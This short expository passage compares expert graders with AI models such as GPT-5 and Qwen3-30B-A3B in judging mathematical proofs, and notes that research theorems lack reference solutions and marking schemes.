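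Expert grades can be wrong too. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that annotators had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained critical errors that the annotators had missed, nine had minor ones, and GPT-5's objection was baseless in only two. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. It therefore makes sense for an expert to reread a proof that people have already approved when a strong model reports a specific flaw in it.

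Human graders will probably remain hardest to replace in research mathematics. Olympiad organizers write a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem, but Ospanov and colleagues point out that a new theorem comes with neither. Writing a good marking scheme without a known solution is an unsolved problem, so for now the grader has to work without either, which is the setting where the models in their study did worst.
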